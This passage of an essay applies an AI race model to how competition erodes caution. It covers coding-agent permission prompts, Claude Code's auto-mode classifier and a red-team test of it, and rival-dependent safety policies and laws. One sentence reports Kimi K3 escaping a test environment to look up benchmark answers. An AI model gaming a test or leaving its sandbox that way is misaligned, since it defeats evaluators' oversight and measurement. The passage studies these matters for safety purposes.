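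Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

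$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, which therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, which is low when its lead is narrow.

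Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

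A developer whose agent gets slower or less useful as the penalty weight λ rises faces a choice similar to the teams' choice of safety level s in the model. The model leaves out much of what happens in an ordinary market, where several companies can succeed at once and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. A company that doesn't pay for all the damage its agent does has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

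### Making caution cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues suggest, among other things, favoring technologies in which risk-taking brings little advantage. TurnTrout makes a related argument for the buffer theorem: knowing how to set the allowance R makes impact-limited agents more competitive. In the earlier example, a nervous designer without the theorem might leave R at 1, where the agent may do nothing, and lose every customer, while a designer who knows the theorem's four numbers can set R to 3.3 immediately.

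This removes the performance loss from being more cautious than necessary, but not the loss from giving up plans that only a looser setting allows. In the same example, the best satisfactory plan earns 0.7, while a catastrophic plan can earn 1. If the damage takes years to appear, the rival with the looser setting looks better until then.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, many of which ask for permission before they act, provide some evidence of how paying users treat a cautious setting. An approval prompt is only analogous to an impact penalty, since it neither measures impact nor subtracts from a reward. But like a penalty, it adds a small burden at every step to prevent a rare harm, and users can make the agent ask less often.

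Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people got tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which was safe but took work to maintain, or by turning off all permission checks, which was unsafe in most situations.

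Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

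Anthropic notes another possible explanation, which is that some users may just be changing a default that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption can come too late, although this matters less if most actions are reversible. On Anthropic's public API, which other developers use to build agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

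The API data also show that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the most ambitious tasks may get the least checking per action.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If real users catch dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6% of the time), and catch none when the checks are off, the strict default would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands. An impact penalty set so high that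 owners disable it would have the same problem.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps, extending it beyond coding. Cursor, another coding tool, also uses automated review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for automated review as Anthropic does, that people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

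Auto mode fits TurnTrout's argument about competitiveness. The classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did, and it takes less of users' time. Team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, though these customers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some limits are still fixed, since Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination.

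But people now see fewer of the agent's actions, so more depends on the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of dangerous behavior. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

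AI companies' safety policies are a more distant analogue. They govern which models a company trains and releases and what safeguards it applies. They contain no number like λ, but they show how companies plan to respond if a rival is less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI published the framework.

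Suppose several developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and all have adopted OpenAI's conditions. A newcomer then releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. If the others judge that the harm is now possible anyway, each may lower its safeguards to just above 3, because the conditions require only that they stay ahead of the newcomer. The least careful developer therefore sets the lower limit for all the others.

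The reasoning resembles the choice of baseline in an impact measure. OpenAI would compare the risk with its model to the risk in a world that already contains the rival's model, and against that baseline another dangerous model may seem to change little. The same oversight occurs in *low impact*, where each of two AIs assigned itself almost no impact because the other would have acted anyway.

Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response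 to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying, in two situations, the development or deployment of models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

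The commitment to delay while in the lead resembles the equilibrium in the race model, where the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it falls as the lead shrinks. The commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the agreements that Armstrong and colleagues suggest for escaping the equilibrium. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, where the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do, including those against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

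### A developer that gave up performance

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released model solved 81%. A competing open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts put Moonshot behind DeepSeek on this test.

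Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's hacking ability is a counterexample to the claim that competition always removes caution, but the sacrifice was limited. The released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. It also stayed competitive at ordinary coding, scoring 65.7% on a test where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot kept the coding ability that many customers pay for while reducing a hacking ability that few do. An impact penalty can't always be this selective, because it may penalize the useful work itself.

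Moonshot also had its own reasons to look careful. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Outside pressure can therefore encourage caution as well as discourage it.

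### Legal floors

A law can protect careful developers by requiring their rivals to be as cautious. In the race model with five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, every team chooses s = 0.4. If a law required at least 0.7, all five would choose exactly 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 30%. No team would fall behind, because all would slow down equally. A team not subject to the law could still choose a lower level.

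Current laws mostly require openness and leave the level of caution to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027 and require incident reports within 72 hours. Developers can't loosen their frameworks in secret, but the frameworks they publish may still be weak.

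GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU AI Act. Companies' own rules can still be stricter than the law. OpenAI, for example, says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the California and EU requirements. Competition could therefore weaken those practices before reaching any legal minimum. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and for countries to harmonize their standards.

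### Erosion and justified loosening

Loosening a cautious setting is justified if people have learned that the performance it sacrificed outweighed the harm it prevented, perhaps because the agent has improved. Caution erodes if people loosen the setting without such evidence, because they are tired of it or because a rival has loosened its own. Dropping the KL term from a training recipe, for example, could be either.

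A user's own experience provides little evidence about rare harms. After N sessions without an accident, a user can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/N, so 750 clean sessions rule out a rate above about 1 in 250. That may justify less worry about common mistakes, but not about an accident that happens once in 10,000 sessions. A company can observe the roughly 30,000 clean sessions needed to rule that out, but a single user can't.

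Caution can also erode over a much shorter period. Anthropic's testers refused fewer of the planted commands as a session went on. A run of harmless requests may be evidence that most requests are harmless, but it doesn't make a clearly dangerous command any safer.

The evidence for replacing manual approval is stronger, because Anthropic compared how the two systems perform. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. These percentages don't give the overall rates. If the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the comparison. The share of sessions flagged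 in each mode would show which has the lower overall rate, provided the systems detect harm equally well in both.

Several kinds of data would help tell the two apart:

| What to measure | Justified loosening | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per task, at similar difficulty | steady or falling | rising |
| Share of planted dangerous actions caught | steady or rising | falling |
| What happens just before the change | new test results or a safer model | a rival's release, or complaints about delay |
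| Response to a serious accident | people tighten the setting | people leave it loose |

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it. Users may have been gaining justified trust, taking on more ambitious projects or becoming careless. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by following the same users over time and comparing their accident rates on similar tasks.

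Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety policy. A setting that responds to evidence should move in both directions, as the self-adjusting λ described earlier does when it rises after harm and falls without it. In 2024, the company added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In the same revision, it dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer in its testing, because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty is a good reason to doubt the sixfold figure, but it supports a larger buffer as much as a smaller one.

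Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite of its policy by arguing that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. The rewrite fits neither category well, because Anthropic didn't claim that the models had turned out to be less dangerous, and it didn't loosen the policy through inattention. Testing its argument would require evidence about how rivals respond when a leading developer slows down, and about how much safety work depends on staying at the frontier.

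Accident records can't provide evidence about the worst outcomes in time. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tasks without one. A developer who loosened the setting to collect that record would already be taking the risk.
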